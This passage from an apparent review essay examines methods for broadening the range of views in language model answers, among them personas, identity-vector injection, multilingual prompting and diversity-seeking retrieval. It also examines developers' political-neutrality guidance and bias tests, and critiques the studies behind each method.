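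The same caution applies to Yao's advice to use more personas instead of more detailed ones. When Yao split the 20 full profiles into groups of five, 59% to 82% of one group's clusters had no match in another group, depending on the model. Some of those clusters would have had no match even if the same five personas had answered again.

### Whether the personas speak for anyone

A larger range of points is useful only if people hold or could defend them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model given a persona with a demographic label misportrays the group, by presenting it as outsiders imagine it, and flattens it, by making its members seem more alike than they are.

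They trace misportrayal to the training data. Most text online does not state who wrote it, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer is often not blind. A model given the label therefore draws more on writing about the group than on writing by its members.

To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, produced 100 answers for each identity. The questions required written answers on subjects such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. The researchers then used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of imitators.

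On the question about life in American society, the six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were significantly closer to the imitators' in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, whereas a real person with impaired vision would presumably discuss immigration itself.

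The evidence for flattening is more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than the members of each group did. When placed on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall on only three of the points. The models often described non-binary life as a struggle to have others respect one's pronouns, while participants described a wider range of experiences, including using more than one set of pronouns. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

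Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame flattening on the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely answer. This is doubtful, because a base model does best in training when it reproduces the proportions in its data. All four models they tested had gone through some post-training, which is the more likely cause. If so, flattening would be easier to reduce than they suggest. Misportrayal could occur without post-training, since even a model that perfectly reproduced its training text would repeat what outsiders write about a group.

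They also tested personas just to get more varied answers, which is the use closest to Yao's. Demographic labels were never necessary for this. Short descriptions of pets, food and hobbies usually gave the widest range, and star signs and personality types did well for one model. This fits Yao's finding that an occupation accounts for most of the effect. It also suggests that the variety comes from changing the prompt and need not reflect what any group thinks. Where a prompt must indicate a group, a name common in that group often brought answers closer to those of Black men and women than stating their race did, though not in every model.

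### Checks that need little human data

Comparing every simulated answer with survey results would defeat the purpose of simulating. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three checks that take less work in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* They asked models to rate the potential harm of 160 claims, answering as a man, as a woman and from a neutral or average point of view. No model passed all three checks.

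One check is whether the neutral answers fall between the averages for simulated men and simulated women. If the men rate a claim at 3 on average and the women at 4, the average for both must lie between 3 and 4. The neutral answers fell within this range in only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic. In the rest, they were more extreme than the answers of either gender. This is not strictly a contradiction if the model interprets "neutral" as its own judgment, but such answers can't be used as a population average.

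Another check is whether the answers stay the same when the model is updated. The ratings that male personas gave to claims about Black Americans moved by about two points between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. A shift that large presumably came from the update rather than from a change in American men's opinions over those five months.

The last check relies on common knowledge about where men and women differ. They should not differ over a harmless claim such as "A circle is round", but they should differ over some claims about abortion. GPT-3.5 produced a gender gap even on the obvious claims. GPT-4 and Llama 3 made the opposite error, showing almost no gap on abortion, where the human participants did differ. Neumann and colleagues think that some newer models may avoid showing disagreement between groups. The models tested are old, but the checks also apply to newer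 ones, though passing them would not prove that the simulated opinions are right.

More recent work has found both errors in the same models. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, and had the models answer a personality questionnaire and judge 131 moral scenarios as each persona. On the moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. On each of 17 scenarios, one small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. On the personality questionnaire, though, the models exaggerated the differences between personas. In the models that followed the profiles most closely, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations.

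Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary groups of people. That comparison is unfair, because they had assigned the personas opposite levels of the trait in question. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a population differ by about four standard deviations. A difference of six standard deviations is still too large, and some models exceeded ten. The result shows that a model can follow a profile without resembling a person. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, likewise found that choosing the model that reacts more strongly to personas can worsen the fit with human surveys. Adjusting the temperature removed most of that loss, but the models still put some groups in the wrong order.

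Xiao and colleagues also increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, but this hardly brought the simulated answers closer to the range found among 2,058 people. Yao's advice to add personas may still hold for the smaller step from five to 20, and for written opinions, where a persona with a new occupation can make a new point. A questionnaire with five answer options does not allow that. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that adding detail to personas will not help either, because a persona is a fixed description, while people behave differently from one situation to the next.

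### What breadth can and cannot establish

Yao answers such objections by arguing that a simulation must have breadth before it can be faithful. A simulation cannot match a public that divides 60/30/10 over car-free streets if one of the three positions never appears. Yao does not claim that breadth proves a simulation is faithful. The measures could even reward implausible or irrelevant opinions.

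This is a fair defence of using personas to collect candidate views, but it doesn't justify reading the results as a poll. Whoever writes the personas largely decides the proportions. A group of ten shopkeepers and two cyclists will produce a different majority if the numbers are swapped, even if the model plays every part perfectly. A view also doesn't become more credible because a persona expressed it, so the collected views still need checking against surveys or people's own writing, as do the unlikely answers from verbalized sampling.

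Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also think supplementing people is easier to justify than replacing them. The harms also differ. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues' *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* separates the risk that simulated answers are scientifically invalid from the risk that they misrepresent a group as a source of knowledge. Someone who only wants a longer list of arguments can delete the invalid ones later. But attributing an argument on that list to blind people misrepresents them even if the argument is good.

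### Changing the model's internal representation of identity

Parametric Social Identity Injection is meant to improve simulated opinions by intervening inside the model. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of 500 simulated people became more different from one another in the middle layers, then more alike again in the upper ones. They infer that the effect of a written persona fades before the model produces an answer.

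Their method builds a list of numbers, or vector, for each value of a demographic attribute and adds it to the hidden states directly:

1. The model answers a set of questions while playing people with a given value, such as a particular religion.
2. The program averages the hidden states over those answers.
3. It subtracts the average for all values of the attribute. If the average is (3, 1) for one religion and (2, 2) for all of them, the vector for that religion is (1, −1).
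4. When the model later simulates a person, the program adds the vectors for that person's attributes, together with some random noise.

For each token, the change is

new hidden state = old hidden state + identity vector + noise

The noise is meant to represent differences between people with the same attributes. The program adds each vector at a chosen layer, lower for family duties and higher for social class or gender. The prompt still contains a written profile. The program also translates the prompt into one of five languages, chosen at random, and adds a vector for that language.

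Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 respondents to the World Values Survey on 259 questions. The table shows the KL divergence between the models' answers and people's, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
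| Persona prompt | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Invented life story | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Identity injection | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Identity injection without noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Identity injection produced the answers closest to the survey results on all four models, and the variety of its answers was also closest to people's. The life stories did better here than Yao's results might suggest, but the experiments measured different things, since Yao never compared the answers with a population's.

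The bottom row shows that without the noise, the method did about as well as the life stories, which suggests that its advantage over them came from the noise. The noise carries no information about anyone's identity, but it spreads the answers over more options. People's answers to the survey are also well spread, so this alone brings the totals closer to theirs. The identity vectors also seem to help, since removing them raised the divergence further, to between 0.67 and 0.97. However, this probably removed the noise as well, because the program adds the two together.

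Wang, Zhou and colleagues also used the smaller Qwen model to pick the layer for each attribute that best fit human answers, so that model's score is partly a result of tuning. The other three models improved too, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

Identity injection addresses flattening more directly than misportrayal. The vectors come from the model's portrayals of each identity, so if the model portrays a religious person as an outsider imagines one, the vector will preserve that caricature and apply it at every token. This problem could not show up in the main results, because they compare the pooled answers of all simulated respondents with the pooled answers of all the people. As in the example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model can match the total while giving each group the other's opinions.

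## Prompting in other languages and retrieving more sources

A persona changes the role the model plays, but the model still answers from what it learned in training, usually in English. Two other methods aim to change the information the model uses. Prompting in another language is meant to draw on what the model learned from text in that language, and retrieval adds passages from outside documents to the prompt.

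### Multilingual prompting

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, tested the first method with English, Chinese and Japanese:

1. A program writes one version of the question for each language and adds a cultural cue. The basic cue is a sentence such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant". The enhanced cue adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, such as Beijing and Peking duck.
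2. The program uses a translation of each version, including the cue, in the matching language.
3. The model answers each version separately.
4. GPT-4o-mini translates the answers back into English, and the program joins them together.

Translation alone did not increase diversity in preliminary tests, so the cue is necessary. The researchers also tried the cues in English to separate their effect from that of translation.

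Their main test used statements about everyday conduct that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with, such as "You should not feel obligated to go to your family reunions". GPT-4o wrote two reasons to agree with each statement and two to disagree, and the models had to choose one of the four. Each method produced three choices per statement. The researchers calculated the entropy of the choices and divided it by the highest value that three choices can reach. They did this once for which of the four reasons was chosen and once for only whether the choice agreed or disagreed with the statement.

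The average score for agreement is the share of statements on which the three choices were not all on the same side. If all three are on the same side, the entropy is 0, and so is the score. If they split two to one, the entropy is −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) = 0.637, the maximum, so the score is 1.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
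| English, temperature 1.3 | 12.8% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| English, random personas | 15.0% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Basic cue, English | 17.2% | 9.6% | 8.6% | 20.8% |
| Basic cue, translated | 21.0% | 17.6% | 21.8% | 46.5% |
| Enhanced cue, English | 24.5% | 10.2% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Enhanced cue, translated | 24.7% | 19.0% | 22.2% | 46.9% |

Multilingual prompting produced more disagreement than a higher temperature or personas on every model. But the personas were a Hollywood hiring manager, a biologist and a nightclub security guard, while the enhanced cues are also personas, with different nationalities. Comparing the same cue with and without translation is a fairer test of the effect of language. Translation added almost nothing to the enhanced cue on GPT-4o, but much more on the other three models.

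Even the highest figures are below what people would produce. If a share p of people agree with a statement, three people chosen at random will split with probability 3p(1 − p). This is 75% when half agree and 56% when a quarter agree.

The scores also do not show which language produced the dissenting choice, or whether Chinese or Japanese speakers would have made it. Some of the disagreement may come from misunderstanding, especially in the smallest model. The researchers checked for this with ten questions per language that had one sensible answer and three absurd ones. Llama 8B chose the sensible answer nine times out of ten in each language, so it was not guessing, but the check was too easy to detect subtler errors.

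A second task, naming people in various professions, gives better evidence of validity. The researchers sampled Chinese names from the answers and had annotators search for each person online. With the basic cue, 77 of 105 names belonged to a real person in the right profession when the cue was in English, compared with 92 when it was in Chinese. The enhanced cue raised these figures to 85 and 97. The annotators were English speakers in the United States, so they may have missed people documented only in Chinese. Still, the result suggests that a cultural cue in English leads a model to invent more people. On a contested question, such a cue might likewise produce an outsider's idea of what Chinese people think.

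### Similar answers within each language

Switching to another language is not enough to make a model's answers varied. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), 23 open-weight models each gave 50 answers to 390 questions in 13 languages. The questions came from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. At least three people had answered each question, which gives the study the human comparison that the original Artificial Hivemind study lacked.

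The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The last two figures are the most comparable, since each compares different respondents. The first comes from asking one model repeatedly, so comparing it with the human figure shows the variety that users lose when one model replaces many people, as did the small test by Shur-Ofry and colleagues.

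The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers cut all the texts to 500 characters and measured them again with a second embedding model. The gap between one model and different people fell only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134. They also found a gap in every language using a measure based on shared four-character strings instead of embeddings.

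The gap was smallest in Basque, where people's answers were slightly more alike than different models' answers. To explain such differences, the researchers measured how well each model translated into each language. The better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers were compared with people's. Some of the variety in weaker models' answers reflects failure, since the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Japanese and Basque. But the pattern remained when the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language. This may mean that models' answers in smaller languages will become more uniform as models improve, though the study did not follow any model over time.

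Each language had its own questions, so the study can't show how much an answer in Basque differs from an answer to the same question in English, which is the difference multilingual prompting depends on.

A variant of the method changes only the language in which a model reasons. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, started the model's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" in another language, then started its answer in English. Out of 15 answers to each question, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct ones when it reasoned in English and an average of 5.4 when it reasoned in a single other language. Its quality score fell from 96.8 to 95.8 out of 100. Three other models showed similar gains in diversity.

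All 15 answers in that comparison used the same reasoning language, so the gain did not come from combining several cultures. The gain was largest for languages that the model represented internally as furthest from English. The model's weaker command of those languages could explain this, which would fit the pattern Davey and colleagues found. Mixing the reasoning languages increased variety further, and Xu and Zhang report that it also covered more cultural values than multilingual prompting. The method also avoids the need to translate the answers.

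### How language changes the side an answer takes

The tests above treat disagreement between languages as a success. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) examined which side the answers took. They asked nine models about 24 political issues, with three wordings of each question, and counted the majority answer as the model's stance. For issues tied to particular countries, they also translated the questions into the local languages.

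One issue was the dispute between Turkey and Greece over islands in the Aegean Sea. In English, all nine models sided with Greece. GPT-4o-mini also sided with Greece when asked in Greek, but with Turkey when asked in Turkish. Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and seven models could answer the translated questions. The stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue (36.7%).

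Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Many of the questions offered only two options, and each stance was based on three answers sampled at a temperature of 0.9. With two options, a model with no preference would give different majorities in two languages half the time. On the dispute over Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave mixed answers to the three English wordings, so a reversal means little. GPT-4o-mini's reversal on the Aegean is harder to dismiss as chance, because its answers to all three English wordings agreed.

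Translation may explain other differences between the answers. The English question about the war in Ukraine asks which side is justified. The Russian version that Alali and colleagues print has no word for "justified" and asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict, so a different answer to it would not be a different opinion on the English question.

Among the seven models, translation changed the stance 30 times and a brief argument for the opposite side changed it 27 times. These counts are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested translation on only 18 issues but, on issues with two languages, counted a change in either one. With every method, all seven models said that Palestinians are oppressed, and DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea.

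*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers about Russia and Ukraine in 112 languages, using prompts that did not mention a nationality. Answers leaned more towards Russia in the official languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably and where governments gave Ukraine less aid and voted in its favour less often at the United Nations. The paper suggests that information warfare may contribute to this pattern by shaping models' training text.

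The language of a prompt can shift answers in different directions depending on the topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how the point that models treat as neutral shifts across 16 languages and 14 topics. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. On public transport, Portuguese differed from another language in the same direction in all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics. A developer therefore cannot correct for a language by making the same adjustment on every topic.

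### One reader or two populations

Whether these differences are useful depends on who sees the answers. Suppose a model supports Turkey in 90% of its Turkish answers and Greece in 90% of its Greek ones. Someone who collects equal numbers of both gets an even split, with an effective number of two positions. This is the intended result of multilingual prompting, and it brings the reader closer to Overton pluralism.

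In ordinary use, nobody combines the answers from the two languages. A Turkish speaker and a Greek speaker each get answers split 90/10, with an effective number of 1.38, and mostly read the case for their own country. A diversity score for the pooled answers would be just as high as before. But the model would be giving two populations opposite accounts of a dispute between them, and neither would have reason to suspect it.

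Some of this variation may be justified. If a model's answers should match the views of a population, Turkish answers could reasonably match opinion in Turkey. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that differences between languages follow real differences in opinion. But a language is a poor substitute for a population. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City would get the same answers, while Greeks would get different answers depending on whether they asked in English or Greek. People who disagree with the majority in their country would be served worst, because their language would steer the model towards the majority's position.

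Turkish and Greek answers should describe the same treaties, even if they give different weight to security and legal title. The stance labels that Alali and colleagues used cannot show whether a reversal came from different priorities or different facts. A developer could find out by translating the answers into one language and comparing their factual claims separately from their conclusions.

All nine models' English answers favored Greece, so making the answers in other languages match the English ones would give everyone the same one-sided position. Setting out both countries' claims in every language would avoid both the one-sidedness and the inconsistency between languages.

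### Counting claims with and without retrieval

In retrieval, a program searches for documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. In research led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright and colleagues compared 27 models with and without retrieval. They used 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, universal basic income, and people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, they sent 200 differently worded requests, including one for an essay. They then grouped the roughly 70 million claims in the responses by meaning.

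Equal numbers of claims would not give a fair comparison. A small sample may contain nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer, but only part of what a varied one does. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

completeness = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × [(n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of clusters with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 claims include 20 clusters with one claim and 10 with two, completeness is about 0.80, so the next claim has about a 20% chance of being new. The researchers reduced the models' samples to the same completeness before calculating the effective number of claims.

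The baseline was the text of up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic. It contained an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. GPT-5 was thus 15.7% less diverse than web search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news article about the study, mistakenly gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse web search was than GPT-5. The true gap may be larger, because the search samples were often less complete than the models'.

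Retrieval closed roughly 30% of the gap between models and search. The researchers estimated an average of 940 claims for models without retrieval, about 1,600 with it and about 3,110 for search. Small models produced about 220 more effective claims than medium ones, and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so return to the same facts, but they did not test this explanation.

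These figures measure the range of information, not the range of opinion. A founding date counts as much as a reason to support a policy, and a false claim counts as much as a true one. A search result may also include material that has little to do with the question.

The benefit of retrieval varied by country. It was larger for topics whose search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers ran their searches from the United States. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained most, along with general topics.

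They also compared the answers models gave without retrieval against Wikipedia pages in English and in local languages. On topics from five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones. The reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks in English about another country's history therefore tends to get the English-language version. Combining this section's two methods by searching in the local language might help.

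### DIVERGE

More varied documents do not necessarily lead to more varied answers, because a model can pick the same points from them each time. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, designed a system that chooses a different viewpoint before each search:

1. The system answers the question with ordinary retrieval and summarises the viewpoints in its answer.
2. The model reads the list of viewpoints so far and proposes one that is missing.
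3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint, and the system searches the web.
4. The system ranks the documents. It favours those relevant to the query and marks down those that resemble documents from earlier rounds or others already chosen in this one.
5. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint, using those documents, and revises it to make sure that it addresses the original question.
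6. The system adds the viewpoint and documents to its record and returns to step 2 until it has enough answers.

On the street question, the model might first write an answer in favour of broad expansion. It could then propose the viewpoint of shopkeepers who need deliveries, search for evidence about trade on car-free streets, and write a second answer in favour of exemptions.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 100 everyday requests and 100 requests about political and social issues, with ten answers to each. They split the answers into claims and used an embedding threshold to measure the share that were distinct. A model also scored the answers for quality on a five-point scale. The table shows both results for the political and social issues.

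| Method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking ten times | 46%, 4.85 | 43%, 4.92 | 48%, 4.52 | 29%, 4.29 |
| Verbalized sampling | 84%, 4.49 | 77%, 4.80 | 87%, 4.05 | 88%, 3.32 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 39%, 4.74 | 40%, 4.75 | 34%, 4.35 | 30%, 4.55 |
| DIVERGE | 85%, 4.80 | 75%, 4.85 | 86%, 4.50 | 79%, 4.45 |

Compared with asking the same question ten times, DIVERGE greatly increased the share of distinct claims with little change in quality. Verbalized sampling increased it about as much but lowered quality, especially for Qwen3. On GPT-5.1, the two methods were nearly equal. In a separate comparison, ten answers from DIVERGE took about 31 minutes, mostly for web searches, and cost 17.5 cents, while verbalized sampling took 38 seconds and cost 1.2 cents. For a strong model, DIVERGE is worth the extra time and money mainly when the answers need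 sources.

Ordinary retrieval lowered the share of distinct claims on three of the four models, which seems to contradict Wright and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the studies' methods. Wright and colleagues sent 200 different requests per topic, which could bring up different passages, and shuffled the order of the most relevant ones. Hu and colleagues asked one question ten times, so the model probably saw much the same passages each time. The studies also measured diversity differently. Both diversity scores for DIVERGE use embeddings, and the benefit of retrieval that Wright and colleagues found disappeared when they measured diversity by the embedding similarity of whole responses.

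Hu and colleagues also tried to improve ordinary retrieval by choosing more varied documents, shuffling them and searching with several queries. With all three changes, the share of distinct claims on political and social issues was only 35% to 46%. This supports their view that the model needs a new viewpoint to write from, as well as new material.

The quality scores are a reasonable but imprecise guide. On answers that people had already rated, the model judge agreed with the average human rating slightly less closely than a single person did. When the researchers examined 30 of DIVERGE's weaker answers, 40% had drifted from what the user wanted, 30% gave overly generic advice and 17% dwelt on side issues. Looking for a new viewpoint ten times naturally risks these problems, since the later viewpoints may be new only because they are less relevant.

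### Search rankings and weak sources

In DIVERGE, the model proposes a viewpoint before it has seen any evidence for it. The model doesn't search for views it never thinks of, though they may still turn up in documents found for another purpose. For the views it does propose, the search provides sources but doesn't test the claim. If the model searches for evidence that car-free streets ruin local shops, it will find pages that make this claim, whether or not the evidence as a whole supports it.

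How the system selects pages also affects which views it finds. DIVERGE removes social media pages and PDF files. This avoids much unreliable or unreadable material, but it also excludes opinions that ordinary people post on social media and many reports by governments and researchers. A search engine then ranks the remaining pages, and its ranking does not measure how many people hold a view, so a well-funded campaign with many pages can outrank a common opinion that few people write about.

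Ten answers from ten viewpoints can also create false balance, and links may make a fringe position look better supported than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system may still underrepresent minorities, and that seeking diverse information on medicine or finance could expose people to more inaccurate advice. Wright and colleagues are concerned that if language models write more of the pages that search engines find, retrieval will over time return the same uniform text it was meant to supplement.

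Unlike methods that rely on the model's memory, retrieval lets a reader open the source and see who holds the view and on what grounds. This only works if the source supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search products and "deep research" tools, which run many searches before writing a report. The deep research version of GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate questions, and Microsoft's Copilot did so for 94.8%. The sources listed by Perplexity's deep research tool did not support 97.5% of its statements. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the deep research tools.

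## Instructing a model to be neutral or to give both sides

A model with better sources can still argue only one side, so developers also tell their models how to handle contested questions. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. OpenAI and Anthropic have published longer guidance with similar aims.

A developer can put the instruction in the system prompt, or reward the model during training for answers that follow it. A user can add it to a question. The aim is to get more views into a single reply, as Overton pluralism requires, even if repeated replies become more alike. The instruction also weakens the model's stance, as intended.

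### The developers' guidance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, treats questions of fact and questions of value differently. A model should rely on the evidence when asked whether the Earth is flat, but when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should still take a stance on some moral questions, for example by stating clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention among them according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

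The guidance has no rule for a view that is widely accepted but has little evidence. It is also hard to make a strong argument for every view while giving each one space in proportion to its support. If the public splits 60/30/10 over car-free streets, and the 10% want to keep access as it is, a proportional answer of 300 words gives their case 30.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains the default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers may explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new text.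 After comparing the two versions line by line, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls them "philosophically and practically similar" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out comparable aims. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. The guidance therefore covers both steerable and Overton pluralism. Anthropic includes these instructions in the system prompt of its chat product. It has also trained Claude on related character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Developers who build on Claude do not have to follow the guidance.

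### What the companies' tests score

OpenAI tests for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
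- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate view more than others when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0. Bias mostly appeared as personal opinions, lopsided coverage and amplified slant. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

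OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how it answers political questions.

Under OpenAI's standard, the facts, reasoning and coverage in an answer should not depend on the slant of the question. To score well, a model must therefore give people with opposing views much the same account. That is reasonable if the account is fair, but most methods for diversifying answers aim for the opposite.

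Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of task, but from opposing political positions, for example one on Democratic healthcare policies and one on Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

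Two equally good one-sided essays can get the top score for even-handedness, so a high score does not mean that each answer presents both sides. A separate measure is how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. A low figure is not necessarily a fault, since many of the tasks were to write persuasive essays, stories or jokes.

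Llama 4's results show why the measures need to be reported separately. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views nearly as often as Grok 4, but it was by far the least even-handed of the six models and refused the most requests (9%). Meta says it wants Llama to articulate both sides, but the model did not help people on each side equally well.

The comparison between companies is rough. Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts in the test, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, and Anthropic notes that such prompts can appreciably change the scores. The main grader was also an Anthropic model. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of even-handedness judgments, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude's grades depend more than GPT-5's on whether the two answers are comparable in substance and presentation.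 High agreement between models makes the scores repeatable, but two models can misjudge balance in the same way.

Both tests deal mainly with American politics. They measure how even-handed a finished product is, but neither company reports scores for the same model with and without the instruction, so the results don't show how much of the even-handedness comes from the instruction.

### How people rated neutral answers

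Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested the effect of a neutral prompt. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) describes the study for Stanford's business school in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

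When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and phrases such as "careful consideration".

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. With the neutral prompt, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus on this issue". These answers came from different models, so the difference between them cannot be due to the prompt alone. But they illustrate a useful change, because the neutral answer included reasons that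 the one-sided answer lacked.

A model could get a lower rating for bias by keeping the same arguments in the same proportions and adding that the matter is complex and deserves careful consideration. Ratings of perceived slant therefore cannot separate the effect of a new argument from the effect of a cautious tone. Separating them would require counting the positions and arguments in the answers, or showing people a version that adds only the cautious phrases.

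The quality ratings have a similar weakness, because a reader who thinks an answer is fair may rate everything else about it more highly. Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a factually correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral, and calls neutrality "not a panacea". If developers adjusted a model until nobody perceived a slant, they could weaken true statements that one party dislikes, and higher trust would then be harmful.

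### False balance and missing positions

Whether two-sided answers are an improvement depends heavily on the question. Suppose a model always argues for legal euthanasia, citing personal autonomy and the relief of suffering. An instruction to give both sides would add arguments against it, such as the risk that vulnerable patients will be pressured. Evidence can inform a decision about legalization, but it cannot determine how much weight autonomy deserves against protecting patients, so a reader who sees both arguments is better placed to decide.

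Suppose a parent asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found no link, so a model is right to answer "no" every time. If the instruction makes it give a paragraph to each side, the parent may conclude that experts are divided. Diversity scores would still improve, because the reply contains two positions. Validity scores would not fall either if the measure accepts any view that people hold, because some people believe the refuted claim.

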